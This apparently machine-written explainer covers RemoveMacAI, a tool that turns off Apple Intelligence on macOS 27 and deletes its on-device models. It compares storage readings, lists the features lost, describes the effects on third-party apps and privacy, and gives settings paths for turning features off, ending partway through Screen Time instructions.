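# RemoveMacAI: deleting Apple Intelligence models from a Mac to recover storage

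## Apple Intelligence on the Mac and what macOS 27 changed

RemoveMacAI is a free, open-source tool that turns off Apple Intelligence on macOS 27, deletes the AI models the system has downloaded, and stops it from downloading them again. The developer, who goes by omlahore, released it in early October 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and advertises it on the project's page, *RemoveMacAI*, as "One command, fully reversible." The first version had no window or buttons, so users ran it by pasting a line into Terminal, the Mac's program for typed commands. It recovers about 12 GB of storage, according to Zorz (2026) in *RemoveMacAI turns off Apple Intelligence on macOS 27 and deletes its models*.

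The tool found an audience because of a change Apple made in September 2026. Earlier versions of macOS had one switch that turned off all of Apple Intelligence. macOS 27 (Golden Gate) has no such switch, and it keeps the models on the drive even after the owner turns off the features that use them.

### What Apple Intelligence is

Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for the AI features in its operating systems. In its guide to macOS Sequoia (version 15), Apple called it a "personal intelligence system", meaning one that combines generative models, which produce text or images, with the device's information about its owner. The features appear in many apps. Writing Tools proofread and rewrite text, Mail and Messages summarise incoming messages, Genmoji makes new emoji from a description, and Image Playground generates pictures.

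macOS 27 added a good deal to this. The centrepiece is Siri AI, a conversational assistant that, in Apple's description, understands the owner's personal context and what is on the screen, and has an app of its own for past conversations. Photos can now extend a picture beyond its original frame. Calendar creates events from a typed description, and Finder suggests names for files and folders. An owner who never opens the Siri app can still run into Apple Intelligence while tidying a folder.

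Apple Intelligence runs partly on Apple's servers and partly on the Mac. An on-device model is an AI model stored on the Mac's drive and run on its chip, so it can summarise a private email without sending the email anywhere. Apple sets daily limits on some features that rely on server models, including Siri AI and Image Playground, and plans to charge for expanded access.

An on-device model is a very large file of numbers that the Mac has to store before it can run it. Apple says this takes up to 14 GB, depending on the Mac. Running the model also takes memory. Apple Intelligence had required 8 GB of memory since its introduction, but in June 2026 Apple raised that requirement for the first time, for a new on-device model that brings more expressive voices and better dictation, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Most Powerful On-Device AI Now Requires iPhone 17 Pro* (2026).

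Apple provides no way to allow only the on-device part of Apple Intelligence. In *Apple Intelligence Management*, a June 2026 thread on Apple's developer forum, someone asked whether an organisation could allow Apple Intelligence as long as nothing went to a server or to an outside company such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. An Apple product manager answered that it could not. Administrators can only turn off, one by one, the features that might contact a server.

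### How the models reach the Mac

The AI models are separate from macOS itself. The macOS asset service, MobileAsset, downloads, updates and removes them, along with other system components, independently of full system updates. Commenters on MacRumors' *Bypass Siri AI Waitlist on macOS 27 Golden Gate Beta* traced the models to folders with "MobileAsset" and "GenerativeModels" in their names, and noted that the parent folder also holds the Dictionary app's dictionaries.

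Separate delivery explains several things an owner may notice. The models arrive after the upgrade, the next time the Mac is online, as MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Taking up 30GB+ on Some Macs Running macOS 27* (2026) described. If the owner changes Siri's language, Apple Intelligence may stop working until the new language has finished downloading. Around a system update, the models can take up more space than Apple's stated figures because macOS is downloading new models and deleting old ones. Separate delivery also makes removal practical, since the models can be deleted without changing the operating system.

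System Integrity Protection (SIP) stops anyone, even an administrator, from changing protected system files. An owner can turn it off only by restarting the Mac in recovery mode, and turning it off makes the whole system easier to damage or attack. According to a MacRumors report reproduced in Slashdot's *Mac Users Reclaim 12GB+ of Storage With Apple Intelligence Removal Tool* (2026), some older removal tools either turned SIP off or manually deleted files from protected locations, and RemoveMacAI does neither.

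A configuration profile is a file that enforces settings on a Mac once the user or a management server installs it. Each restriction key in a profile forbids one feature, such as image generation. Organisations typically use profiles to manage fleets of machines, as Velasco (2026) noted in *This Tool Will Rid Apple Intelligence AI Integration From macOS 27*, but they also work on private Macs. RemoveMacAI installs a profile, which the owner has to approve in System Settings.

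### The off switch from 2024 to 2026

Apple Intelligence came to the Mac with macOS 15.1 in October 2024. It ran on machines with an M1 chip or newer, according to the University of Miami's *Apple Intelligence on Mac*, and was off until the owner turned it on in System Settings.

The default changed with macOS 15.3 in early 2025. New or newly updated Macs then started with Apple Intelligence on and began downloading the models at once, according to *3 Ways to Delete Apple Intelligence Storage on Your Mac*, a guide by Dr.Buho, which sells clean-up software. But the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence* still called the features opt-in in August 2026, and *Apple Intelligence may become mandatory in iOS and macOS 27*, from the Brazilian technology blog Manual do Usuário, said users could skip them during setup or an update. The accounts are compatible if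 Apple Intelligence was on by default and setup let users decline it, which seems the most likely reading.

According to Tom's Guide, an owner could turn off Apple Intelligence by opening System Settings, choosing "Apple Intelligence & Siri", turning off the switch at the top of the window and confirming. That disabled the features everywhere, including in Siri, and left the rest of the Mac working as before.

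The old switch also freed disk space. The University of Wisconsin–Madison told its users that turning Apple Intelligence off removed the models automatically. According to Dr.Buho, macOS marked the files as safe to delete and cleared them later, with no further action needed from the owner.

In June 2026 Apple released the first beta, or test version, of its new systems without the switch. Manual do Usuário published the settings screens of iOS 26 and the iOS 27 beta side by side, and only the iOS 26 screen had the switch. Those were iPhone screens, but the blog reported the same change for the Mac. Svetlin, an iPhone owner on the MacRumors forum, wrote that the models had downloaded without permission, that the "Apple Intelligence & Siri" menu was now called just "Siri", and that Writing Tools had appeared although Siri was off. Apple could still change this before the final release, and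 Manual do Usuário hoped it would.

Apple released macOS 27 on 14 September without the switch. It now describes Apple Intelligence as "automatically available on eligible devices as part of the operating system", in supported languages and regions. MacRumors called it "a mandatory part of your system" and told readers that they could not prevent the download.

The same release dropped support for Intel processors, as TechInsights' *With macOS 27 Golden Gate, Apple completes its full transition* (2026) reported in June. Every Mac that can run macOS 27 therefore has a chip that Apple lists as supporting Apple Intelligence, whereas macOS 26 still ran on some Intel Macs, which did not have Apple Intelligence. The main exception is that the features do not work on Macs that Apple sold in mainland China.

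### What Apple removed and what it left

Apple removed the single switch for Apple Intelligence, along with the automatic deletion of the models. There are now separate settings for individual features, spread across several apps. The table shows the main ones from Apple's list for macOS 27.

| Feature | Where the owner turns it off or restricts it |
|---|---|
| Siri AI | System Settings |
| Notification summaries | System Settings |
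| Message summaries | Messages |
| Email summaries | Mail |
| Personalized Smart Replies | Mail |
| Voicemail suggestions | Phone |
| Writing prompts | Journal |
| Image creation, Writing Tools, outside extensions such as ChatGPT | Screen Time |

Owners who dislike only the new assistant can also switch to Siri Classic by turning Siri off, clicking the button to turn it on again, and then selecting the classic version.

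Screen Time, Apple's system of parental controls and self-imposed limits, comes closest to the old switch. It groups the controls for image creation, Writing Tools and extensions under "Intelligence & Siri", according to Apple's *Mac User Guide*. But turning features off in macOS 27 does not remove their models, as AppleInsider's *How to remove Apple Intelligence models & reclaim storage in macOS 27* warned. TechSpot's *This script removes Apple Intelligence from macOS 27* reported that macOS downloads the models again during updates, even for people who have turned Siri AI off or don't use it.

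Organisations kept somewhat more control. In the June forum thread, the Apple product manager pointed administrators to configurations that turn off individual features, and said later betas would add management for Siri AI and for Visual Intelligence, which interprets images. RemoveMacAI relies on the same restriction keys, so Apple already lets companies do much of what the tool does on a private Mac.

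### From release to December 2026

- 14 September: Apple released macOS 27, with Siri AI as the main new feature, as Mendes (2026) reported in *macOS 27 Golden Gate now available, here is everything new*.
- 23 September: MacRumors reported that Apple Intelligence was taking up more than 30 GB on some Macs. MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence is eating up to 30GB on some Macs* (2026) took up the complaint two days later.
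- 28 September: Apple released macOS 27.0.1. MacRumors' *Apple Releases macOS Golden Gate 27.0.1 With Bug Fixes* (2026) had only unspecified bug fixes to report.
- 4 October: By this date RemoveMacAI was public on GitHub.
- 5 October: The press picked it up. Help Net Security, HotHardware and Slashdot all ran articles, as did MacRumors with *Mac Users Reclaim Storage With New Apple Intelligence Removal Tool* (2026). By that afternoon the tool was "going viral", in the words of Mendes (2026), in *This tool frees up Apple Intelligence storage on macOS*.
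- 7 October: AppleInsider's *You can turn off & delete Apple Intelligence with an app now* (2026) brought news of a version with an ordinary app window, for people who would rather not use Terminal.
- 26 October: Apple released macOS 27.2, which extended Siri AI from English to French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, according to Mendes (2026), in *macOS 27.2 Golden Gate now available, here's everything new*.
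- 4 December: macOS 27.3 was still in beta. Its new Private Folders feature lets an app request access to particular sensitive folders instead of the whole disk, as Pandey (2026) described in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*.

Within days of the tool's release, commentators were asking whether Apple would have to offer removal itself. Lovejoy (2026), in *Apple may have to officially support Apple Intelligence removal on Macs*, reported John Gruber's suggestion that Apple might need to do so to protect its hardware sales. Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, argued that some organisations forbid AI software outright and cannot use a system that has it built in. They can stay on older versions of macOS for now, but future Macs will not run those versions. Ben (2026), in *macOS 27*, an article for the German site ifun.de, set out this reasoning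 but called an official delete function pure speculation. Apple appears not to have commented on RemoveMacAI, and reporters covering the macOS 27 updates up to early December 2026 have described neither a restored switch nor an option to delete the models.

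## Measuring how much space the models take

Apple Intelligence takes up very different amounts of space on different Macs, so an owner should look up the figure for their own machine before deleting anything. macOS 27 shows it in System Settings:

1. Choose General, then Storage.
2. Find the macOS row, the second from the bottom according to MacTechNews' *Apple Intelligence frisst Speicherplatz*.
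3. Click the circled "i" in that row.

A small window opens, showing the installed version of macOS and, on a separate line, the space Apple Intelligence takes up. The macOS total in the Storage list already includes this space, so adding the two would count it twice.

Apple appears not to have published a list of what the Apple Intelligence line counts, and the line may miss some AI files. ifun.de noted that the models RemoveMacAI deletes include those for spatial photos and for code completion in Xcode, Apple's programming app, and it is unclear whether the line covers all of them. Before removing the models, it therefore helps to also note the drive's free space. Removal is meant to increase that figure, which does not always change by the same amount as the Apple Intelligence line.

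### The missing figure in March 2025

For part of March 2025, testers of the macOS 15.4 beta could not see how much storage Apple Intelligence used. In the second beta, clicking the circled "i" no longer opened a breakdown. Aaron Perris, a MacRumors contributor, spotted the change, and MacRumors' *macOS 15.4 Beta 'Hides' Amount of Storage Used by Apple Intelligence* reported that it persisted in the third beta. Some users accused Apple of hiding how large its AI features had become.

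The figure reappeared on any Mac with System Integrity Protection (SIP) turned off. The iOS developer @b3lla_dev attributed this to Apple making the Apple Intelligence files impossible to view while SIP was on, which prevented System Settings from measuring them. Most people never turn SIP off, so they lost the figure even though the files were still on the drive.

It is less clear whether Apple hid the figure on purpose. heise's *Gigabytes for AI* quoted a software leaker who did not think it was a bug, but added that Apple might still change its mind before the final release. Apple restored the figure for everyone in the fourth beta on 17 March. MacRumors' *Apple No Longer Hiding Apple Intelligence Storage Space Info in macOS 15.4* (2025) described the omission as perhaps unintentional. The quick reversal could mean either that Apple fixed a bug or that it backed down under criticism.

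Mac owners have continued to post readings from macOS 26 and macOS 27, so the line is still there. If it disappears again, the models may still be installed.

### What the total contains

The Storage window shows one total for all the models. In September 2025, a MacBook Air owner who wanted the space back listed the largest individual files in a post on Apple's support forum, *Can I delete two cryptex files associated with Apple Intelligence* (2025). That Mac ran macOS 26.0, which has smaller models than macOS 27, so the sizes do not carry over, but the listing shows what kind of files make up the total.

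| File on macOS 26.0 | Size |
|---|---|
| Image model | 1.9 GB |
| Language model | 1.5 GB |
| First compiled file | 1.4 GB |
| Second compiled file | 1.3 GB |
| All four, by the owner's count | 6.2 GB |
| Apple Intelligence in the Storage window | 9.24 GB |

(The four rounded sizes add up to 6.1 GB.)

Both models were in cryptexes, sealed disk images that macOS can attach to the system without altering it. The compiled files, which hold versions of the models prepared for the Mac's chip, took up 2.7 GB in addition to the 3.4 GB for the models themselves.

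The language model's file name includes "3B", which usually means three billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. The file is 1.5 GB, or about half a byte per parameter. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, which would have made the file about 6 GB, so Apple had already compressed this model heavily.

The four files account for all but about 3 GB of the reported 9.24 GB. The owner listed only the big files, and the rest is presumably smaller models and supporting data. The files were still there even though the owner had switched off every Apple Intelligence option.

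### Apple's figures and what Macs report

Apple's stated requirement has more than tripled in two years. The University of Miami told its users to have 4 GB available for macOS 15.1. By March 2025 Apple's figure was up to 7 GB, and it was still 7 GB for macOS 26, according to Mendes. For macOS 27, Apple gives two limits:

- up to 14 GB on Macs with an M3 chip or later and at least 12 GB of memory
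- up to 8 GB on all other Macs that support Apple Intelligence

The higher limit applies to Macs that can run the more powerful on-device model that Apple announced in June 2026, which it calls AFM 3 Core Advanced. A Mac has to meet both conditions. An M3 Mac with 8 GB of memory belongs to the lower group, and so does an M2 Mac with 24 GB. "About This Mac" in the Apple menu lists the chip and the memory. (MacTechNews put the dividing line at the M4, but that is Apple's threshold for iPads.)

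On many Macs, the Storage window shows the models taking more space than Apple's limit. The table compares the limits with these readings. The macOS 15 and 26 readings come from heise, the support forum post above and two more threads on Apple's forums, *Apple Intelligence taking up storage space, even when it's turned off* and *Apple Intelligence stuck at 100% on macOS 26 Beta 1*. MacDailyNews collected most of the macOS 27 readings from news sites and Reddit. The 14.29 GB reading comes from a screenshot in ifun.de's article on RemoveMacAI.

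| System | Mac | Apple's limit | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS 15.3.1 | heise's test Mac | 7 GB | almost 4.8 GB |
| macOS 15.4.1 | MacBook Pro, Apple Intelligence off | 7 GB | 12.5 GB |
| macOS 26 beta 1 | M4 MacBook Pro | 7 GB | 9.84 GB |
| macOS 26.0 | MacBook Air, all options off | 7 GB | 9.24 GB |
| macOS 27 | M1 MacBook Air and MacBook Neo | 8 GB | about 14 GB |
| macOS 27 | M4 Pro Mac mini | 14 GB | 20.67 GB |
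| macOS 27 beta 7 | M3 MacBook Air | 14 GB | 22.42 GB |
| macOS 27 | M3 Pro MacBook Pro | 14 GB | 24.35 GB |
| macOS 27 | AppleInsider's test Mac | 8 or 14 GB | 27.59 GB |
| macOS 27 Release Candidate | not stated | 8 or 14 GB | 30.16 GB |
| macOS 27.0.1 | not stated | 8 or 14 GB | 14.29 GB |

The 22.42 GB reading comes from Andrew Cunningham's Ars Technica review of macOS 27. *macOS 27 Golden Gate* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Cunningham as writing that Apple Intelligence defines the whole release, down to "the amount of space it takes on your disk."

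Little evidence supports the reports of more than 30 GB. MacDailyNews listed only one reading that high, from a Reddit user running the Release Candidate, the near-final test version. Readings between 20 and 28 GB are better supported because they come from several Macs and include measurements by three news sites.

The 14.29 GB in the screenshot looks like a close match for Apple's 14 GB limit, but the screenshot does not show which Mac it came from. It could be a newer machine almost exactly at its limit, or an older one, like the M1 MacBook Air, well above the 8 GB that Apple allows for.

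### Why the readings exceed Apple's limits

The more powerful model explains why newer Macs report more than older ones, but not why Macs in both groups exceed their own limits. The older readings show that this began before macOS 27. In late September 2026, both MacDailyNews and InternetUA's *Apple Intelligence може займати понад 30 ГБ на деяких Mac* (2026) reported that Apple had not explained the gap. Apple also had not said whether its limits should match the figure in the Storage window. MacDailyNews added that few people had reported similar excesses on iPhones and iPads.

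The overlap of old and new models around a system update could account for the 30.16 GB reading, which is a little more than two full 14 GB sets of models would need. People often install a Release Candidate over an earlier beta, which would leave old models to clear. But the 22.42 GB reading came from a fresh installation, where there should have been no old models. An owner who sees a very high figure just after an update should still check again a few days later before concluding that the Mac needs that much space.

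The Storage window may also overstate how much space the models take. AppleInsider deleted the main models folder on a Mac running macOS 27, and MacDailyNews reported the figures. The Apple Intelligence line fell by about 24.5 GB, from 27.59 GB to 3.07 GB, but free space rose by only about 14 GB, which is over 10 GB less.

The Storage window may count some data twice, or macOS may not yet have released all of the space. heise saw such a delay on macOS 15.3.1. After heise turned Apple Intelligence off, the macOS total stayed at just under 20 GB, compared with the usual 15 GB or less without the AI features. heise suggested that a restart might help. The difference of about 5 GB is close to the 4.8 GB that the Mac reported for Apple Intelligence, so the reported figure seems to have been about right on that older system. A delay might also explain why the two forum users still saw 9.24 and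 12.5 GB after turning the features off.

AppleInsider's gain of 14 GB equals Apple's higher limit. If that Mac was one of the newer ones, Apple's figure may accurately reflect the space the models use, and much of the excess in the 20 and 30 GB readings may exist only in the display. This is a guess based on one test, but it is a good reason to judge any removal by the change in free space. The 14 GB gain is also closer than the larger readings to RemoveMacAI's promised savings of roughly 12 GB.

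### The models as a share of the drive

The space the models take matters more on a smaller drive. Their share of the drive is that space divided by the drive's capacity, so 12 GB of models would take up 4.7% of a 256 GB drive. macOS and drive makers both count a gigabyte as a billion bytes, so the numbers need no conversion.

| Space | Share of 256 GB | Share of 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 12 GB, the saving RemoveMacAI promises | 4.7% | 1.2% |
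| 14.29 GB, the reading in ifun.de's screenshot | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| 30 GB, roughly the highest reading | 11.7% | 3.0% |

MacTechNews described more than 20 GB as almost ten percent of a 256 GB drive, which is a little high. On a drive that size, 20 GB is 7.8%, and even the 22.42 GB on Cunningham's MacBook Air is 8.8%.

These percentages understate the effect on a drive that is nearly full. If a 256 GB drive has 20 GB free, recovering 12 GB increases the free space by 60%, which could make room for a system update or a large video project. On a 1 TB drive with 400 GB free, the same 12 GB adds 3%.

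## Deciding whether to remove the models

Recovering the space means giving up nearly all of Apple Intelligence, including some features that few owners think of as AI, and it also affects other developers' apps. Someone who never talks to Siri may still rely on the suggestions that appear while typing, or on a journaling app that uses Apple's language model.

### What a full removal turns off

The table combines the lists that Zorz and MacTechNews' *Apple Intelligence* published soon after the tool came out.

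| Where the owner meets it | What stops working |
|---|---|
| Siri | Siri itself, "Hey Siri", the menu bar icon |
| Writing | Writing Tools, inline text predictions, smart replies in Mail |
| Summaries | Mail, Messages, Safari, Notes, notifications |
| Making images | Genmoji, Image Playground |
| Photos | Clean Up, extending a picture, spatial photos |
| Interpreting images | Visual Intelligence |
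| Calendar | Natural-language editing of events |
| Shortcuts | The Use Model action |
| Xcode | Predictive code completion |
| ChatGPT | Apple's built-in extension |

RemoveMacAI turns off Siri entirely, so the owner can no longer make even simple spoken requests, such as setting a timer. Someone who only dislikes the new assistant can switch to Siri Classic instead, but the models then stay on the drive.

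Among the other entries, inline text predictions suggest the rest of a word or sentence as the owner types. Clean Up erases unwanted objects from a picture, and spatial photos make a flat picture appear to have depth. In Shortcuts, Apple's app for automating tasks, the Use Model action sends text to an AI model and passes the answer to the next step, so any shortcut that contains it will need reworking. ChatGPT's own app and website should work as before, since they do not run on Apple's models.

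Programmers who remove the models may lose more than code completion. In *No AI model available in Xcode Settings → Intelligence*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a MacBook Pro owner could not find a built-in model in Xcode. According to the Xcode 26 release notes quoted in the accepted answer, programmers must turn on Apple Intelligence before starting Xcode to use its "coding intelligence features". That Mac ran macOS 26.6.2, and macOS 27 may behave differently. The owner instead connected an outside coding agent to Xcode, so programmers who already use one have less to lose.

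### What keeps working

Dictation still works after the Apple Intelligence models are removed. It has its own setting, and RemoveMacAI leaves the dictation speech models on the drive, according to Zorz. It is less clear whether the owner keeps the better dictation that Apple introduced with its more powerful on-device model or goes back to an older version.

A process named Siri also keeps running after the removal and appears in Activity Monitor, the Mac's list of running programs. Zorz explained that in macOS 27 the window for Spotlight, the Mac's search feature, runs under that name. TechSpot wrote that the process "likely" handles Spotlight and some other protected routines. Neither explanation involves the deleted models, so the process is no reason to think the removal failed or to run the tool again.

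### Effects on other developers' apps

Apps from other companies can use Apple's on-device language model through a programming interface called the Foundation Models framework. Their developers then do not have to build a model into the app or pay another company to run one. If the owner deletes Apple's model, the features that depend on it stop working in all of these apps.

Apple (2025) named several apps that had adopted the framework. Gratitude, a journaling app, uses it to write weekly summaries and turn journal entries into affirmations. Train Fitness suggests another exercise when the right equipment is unavailable, and Streaks categorises to-do list tasks. If the models were removed, Gratitude would probably still open and save entries but no longer summarise them. Apple's examples come from across its devices, so some of these apps may not have Mac versions.

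An app should check whether the model is available before offering features that need it. In the sample code in Apple's documentation, the app reads the `availability` property and shows its AI features if the value is `available`. Otherwise, the system returns a reason, and the developer chooses what the app displays for each one. The table lists the main reasons with sample messages from *Getting Started with Apple’s Foundation Models*, a programming tutorial.

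| Reason the system gives | What it means | Sample message to the user |
|---|---|---|
| `deviceNotEligible` | The device cannot run Apple Intelligence | "Apple Intelligence is not available on this device." |
| `appleIntelligenceNotEnabled` | Apple Intelligence is off | "Apple Intelligence is available, but not enabled on this device." |
| `modelNotReady` | The model is still downloading, or the system has another reason | "The model isn't ready. This is usually because it is still downloading." |

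Apple's current sample leaves out `appleIntelligenceNotEnabled`. An earlier version, which *Foundation Models Use Cases* quotes, included it with a note that the app should ask the person to turn on Apple Intelligence. That advice makes little sense on a system without a switch, which may be why Apple dropped it.

In June 2026, a developer testing the first iOS 27 beta reported in *Why is SystemLanguageModel.default.availability tied to user enabling talk / press side button* that apps still received this reason whenever the user had turned off both ways of starting Siri, by voice and with the side button. If macOS 27 works the same way, an owner who keeps Siri off may already have lost these app features and would lose nothing more in those apps by deleting the models.

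Nobody appears to have published a test of which reason apps receive after RemoveMacAI has run. `modelNotReady` would be the most confusing for the user. One developer's code in *Unavailable error is wrong?* responds to it with "Please come back later," but waiting would not help because RemoveMacAI blocks the download. The user could wait for days, or blame the app, without connecting the message to a tool they ran weeks earlier.

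If the developer left out the check, the user may see an error instead. In 2025, developers in *Foundation Model Framework*, another thread on Apple's forum, reported that requests to the model failed with a long technical error that included "There are no underlying assets". At least some were running test software on Macs that did not have the models. Ziqiao Chen of Apple's developer relations team advised always checking availability first, and said Apple did not expect this message to appear even where Apple Intelligence was unavailable. Apple may have fixed it since.

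Most existing apps should handle a missing model, because their developers have always had to plan for one. Apple replied in *Foundation Models as part of OS* that developers should keep checking whether the model was available, since users could turn off Apple Intelligence and some older phones could not run it. Developers who write only for macOS 27 have less reason to test for a missing model, because nearly every Mac that runs it now has the models.

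Some apps that use the framework may not need Apple's on-device model. With macOS 27, Apple opened the framework to any large language model, on the device or on a server. Developers can also use a more capable Apple model on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI requests. An app that uses one of these alternatives could keep working after removal. The owner usually cannot tell which model an app uses, so it is worth asking the developer first.

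### Why owners want the models gone

Storage is the most common complaint. MacTechNews pointed out that Apple's popular base models have only 256 GB and that Apple charges a lot for larger drives. *Mandatory Apple Intelligence* (2026), a post on Michael Tsai's blog, quotes John Gruber as writing that "a dozen GB (or more) is meaningful" even with 512 GB. MacBook owners cannot upgrade the internal drive later, so those who bought the cheapest model have to delete something to make room.

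Others object that they never asked for the features. Gruber was at first unsympathetic and compared asking for a switch for all of Apple Intelligence to asking for one for Spotlight. Tsai answered that people can turn off Spotlight, and that this is a good thing. They disagreed about whether Apple Intelligence is an optional feature or part of how the system works. Apple's past practice supports Tsai's view, since the company offered such a switch for almost two years and the Mac worked without the features.

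Brandon Vigliarolo, whom Tsai also quoted, had a more practical complaint, that Siri AI had "completely ruined Spotlight". Pressing Enter after typing a search brought up an answer from Siri, and reaching an ordinary web search took several extra taps. The mention of taps suggests he was probably describing the iPhone. One of Tsai's readers asked whether turning off Siri would bring back the old search, but nobody in the comments knew. Removing the models from a Mac may therefore not fix Spotlight.

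Some people get little use from the features because of where they live or what language they speak. Svetlin, the iPhone owner who wanted the models gone, called Apple Intelligence "borderline useless" locally and would rather have had the 9 GB for photos. That can change, as it did for some French and Japanese speakers when Siri AI added their languages in October. A Mac in an unsupported region may not have downloaded the models at all, so it makes sense to check the Storage window first.

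Many of the comments also express distrust of AI, which is harder to measure. In *macOS Golden Gate 27*, a thread on the Mac Power Users forum, one person wrote that owners lose disk space "and more importantly control". Another planned to stay on macOS 15 because they were comfortable with AI only outside the operating system. A third replied that older versions would get fewer security updates, which they considered too great a risk. RemoveMacAI lets people in this position install macOS 27, with its security updates, and still do without most of the AI.

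The first of these users also expected local models to heat up the Mac and wear out its battery. Manual do Usuário raised a concern about memory, which matters most on Macs with 8 GB. But a model uses power and memory only while it is running. If the owner has already turned off the features that run it, deleting the files should free disk space but do little for the battery.

### How the public and the press reacted

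The tool became popular quickly. On 10 October, Landymore (2026) reported in *Mac Users Are Nuking Every Trace of Apple AI on Their Machines* that the developer's Reddit post had over a thousand upvotes and the project had nearly 2,000 stars on GitHub. People star a project to bookmark it or show approval, so many of them may never have run the tool.

Reddit users praised RemoveMacAI but regretted that anyone needed it. "Sad to see that you have to debloat macOS like Windows," one wrote, referring to the removal of unwanted preinstalled software. TechSpot reports that a similar Windows tool, RemoveWindowsAI, deletes AI features such as Microsoft's Copilot assistant and can install custom update packages to keep them from returning. A MacTechNews reader asked for a version of RemoveMacAI for the iPhone and iPad, saying nobody wants Apple's intelligence.

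Press coverage was mostly friendly to the tool. Velasco wrote that it "gives control back to users", while the headline of AppleInsider's *Dumb down your Mac* (2026) made removing the models sound like a loss. Landymore was hardest on Apple and called its models "borderline useless". The main evidence was online discussion of Genmoji, one of the least important features on the list, so an owner can't learn much from it about text predictions or Clean Up.

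### Why an owner might keep them

The models let the Mac handle some requests without sending anything to a server. MacTechNews considered this a good reason for Apple to store them on the drive, even though people who never use AI still lose the space. A local model can also answer without an internet connection. The Mac blog The Eclectic Light Company described the on-device AI in macOS 27 as "free and completely private" when used through `fm`, a Terminal command for typing requests.

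Other apps can also use the model. A small developer can offer summaries or suggestions without charging users for server time, and the user's journal or to-do list can stay on the Mac. Apps get a newer version of the model when the owner updates the system. Apple says the one in macOS 27 follows instructions more accurately than the previous version.

Deleting the models to protect privacy could have the opposite effect, because an app that would have processed text on the Mac might send it to a server instead. In *Apple Intelligence language*, a developer described an app that cannot use Apple's model when the device is set to Catalan, which Apple Intelligence does not support. The developer felt forced to send those users' requests to cloud services or use another company's software.

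Later features may also need the deleted models. On Apple's developer forum, a programmer testing the macOS 27.3 beta described a preview that should let Siri AI use functions inside other apps, though it did not yet work in the programmer's test app. The preview gives some idea of what Apple is planning, but it is a fairly weak reason to keep unused models today, because the owner can undo the removal and macOS will download them again. The download is large, and the Mac will need enough free space to hold it.

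### Does removal protect privacy?

Landymore described the people annoyed by the missing switch as "privacy-minded Mac users", but the article gives no evidence about privacy to support this. It then discusses disk space, the usefulness of Genmoji and the tool's popularity, and quotes a Reddit comment about unwanted software.

Privacy is also a poor reason to delete the models, because keeping them on the drive does not send anything to Apple. Some requests do leave the Mac, such as Siri AI requests that Apple's servers process and questions that go to ChatGPT, but an owner concerned about privacy can turn off those features without deleting the models.

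The claim still has some merit. Apple offers no on-device-only setting, as its product manager confirmed in *Apple Intelligence Management*, so turning everything off is simpler than finding each feature that might contact a server and checking again when Apple adds more. The Eclectic Light Company has also noted that Siri's context can include text from the active window, which is a reasonable concern if the window contains a medical letter or a contract.

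Apple says Private Cloud Compute protects requests even after they leave the Mac, and the same blog explained in September how it keeps Siri AI requests private. Owners can partly check this with an Apple Intelligence Report, a record of AI requests that macOS can produce. The blog's author released a free app called AIRer that makes the reports easier to read. Someone who is worried about privacy but likes Writing Tools could look at a week's report before deciding.

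RemoveMacAI improves privacy for an owner who was using Siri AI or the ChatGPT extension, because it applies restrictions that turn them off. Deleting the models frees disk space but does not improve privacy further.

### Reasons to think twice

Mendes told 9to5Mac's readers in the headline to "think twice before using it". ソフトアンテナ's *Apple Intelligence削除ツール「RemoveMacAI」登場、便利だけどリスクあり*, a Japanese article that cites 9to5Mac's, lists three risks:

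- A macOS update could change how the system works internally, so that the tool can no longer delete the models or has unexpected effects.
- Apps that use Apple's on-device models could lose features or stop working.
- Apple could block the tool, for instance by tightening restrictions in macOS, or the project could disappear from GitHub.

The effect on apps matters most because it begins as soon as the owner removes the models. The other two risks depend on what Apple does. If an update only undid the tool's work, the models would return and take up storage again. An update that left the restrictions in place but broke the command that removes them would be more troublesome. There is no sign of this so far, but ソフトアンテナ advises people who value stability to be careful, which seems sensible for a Mac that someone needs for work.

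TechRadar's *Fed up with Apple Intelligence?* reported that the app version recovered 12 GB in a hands-on trial. Its writer, Alex Blake, found the app easier to understand than the Terminal command but told readers not to ignore its "scary warnings". Both versions also carry the risk of running a stranger's code with access to system settings.

### Which choice suits which owner

Removing the models makes the most sense for someone who has a nearly full 256 GB Mac and uses no AI features. They should first check the table of lost features for anything they use without thinking of it as AI, especially text predictions, and find out whether any of their apps rely on Apple's model.

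Someone who uses only a few of the features and does not need the space can turn off the ones they dislike in settings and leave the models alone. If they do need the space, RemoveMacAI can keep chosen features and remove the rest, but this may save much less than 12 GB. Keeping Writing Tools or summaries, for example, probably requires keeping the main language model, which is one of the larger files.

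An owner whose apps depend on the Foundation Models framework is better off keeping the models and looking for space elsewhere, such as old downloads or videos that could move to an external drive. An owner worried about privacy can turn off Siri AI and the ChatGPT extension, which are two of the main ways requests leave the Mac. Turning off Siri may also affect AI features in other apps, so they should then check that the features they care about still work.

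## Removing the models without the tool

A Mac owner who doesn't want to use RemoveMacAI can turn off AI features in Apple's settings or delete the model folders by hand. Turning off the features is safe and easy to reverse, but it frees no space. Deleting the folders frees space, though this involves restarting into recovery mode and typing commands that can do real damage. Several people who tried deleting them in 2025 found that macOS soon downloaded the models again.

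### Turning features off in Apple's settings

macOS 27 has separate switches for the main features. The table gives the path to each, following instructions from MacPaw, which makes the clean-up app CleanMyMac.

| Feature | Path |
|---|---|
| Siri AI | System Settings > Siri > Turn Off Siri, then the same button again to confirm |
| Siri Classic instead of Siri AI | After turning Siri off, Turn On Siri > Use Siri Classic |
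| Notification summaries | System Settings > Notifications > Summarize Notifications |
| Message summaries | Messages > Settings > Summarize Messages |
| Email summaries | Mail > Settings > Viewing > Summarize Message Previews |
| Smart replies | Mail > Settings > Composing > Personalize Smart Replies |

Going by its name, the last switch may only stop Mail from tailoring its suggested replies to the owner, without removing the suggestions.

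MacPaw presents these steps as a way to disable Apple Intelligence "completely", but they don't block Writing Tools or image generation. For those, the owner needs Screen Time. Apple's *Block features or content with Screen Time on Mac* gives this route:

1. Open System Settings and click Screen Time, turning it on if it is off.
2. Click Content & Privacy Restrictions, then Siri.
3. Choose whether to allow Siri AI, only the classic version, or no Siri at all.
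4. Block individual capabilities, such as Image Creation.

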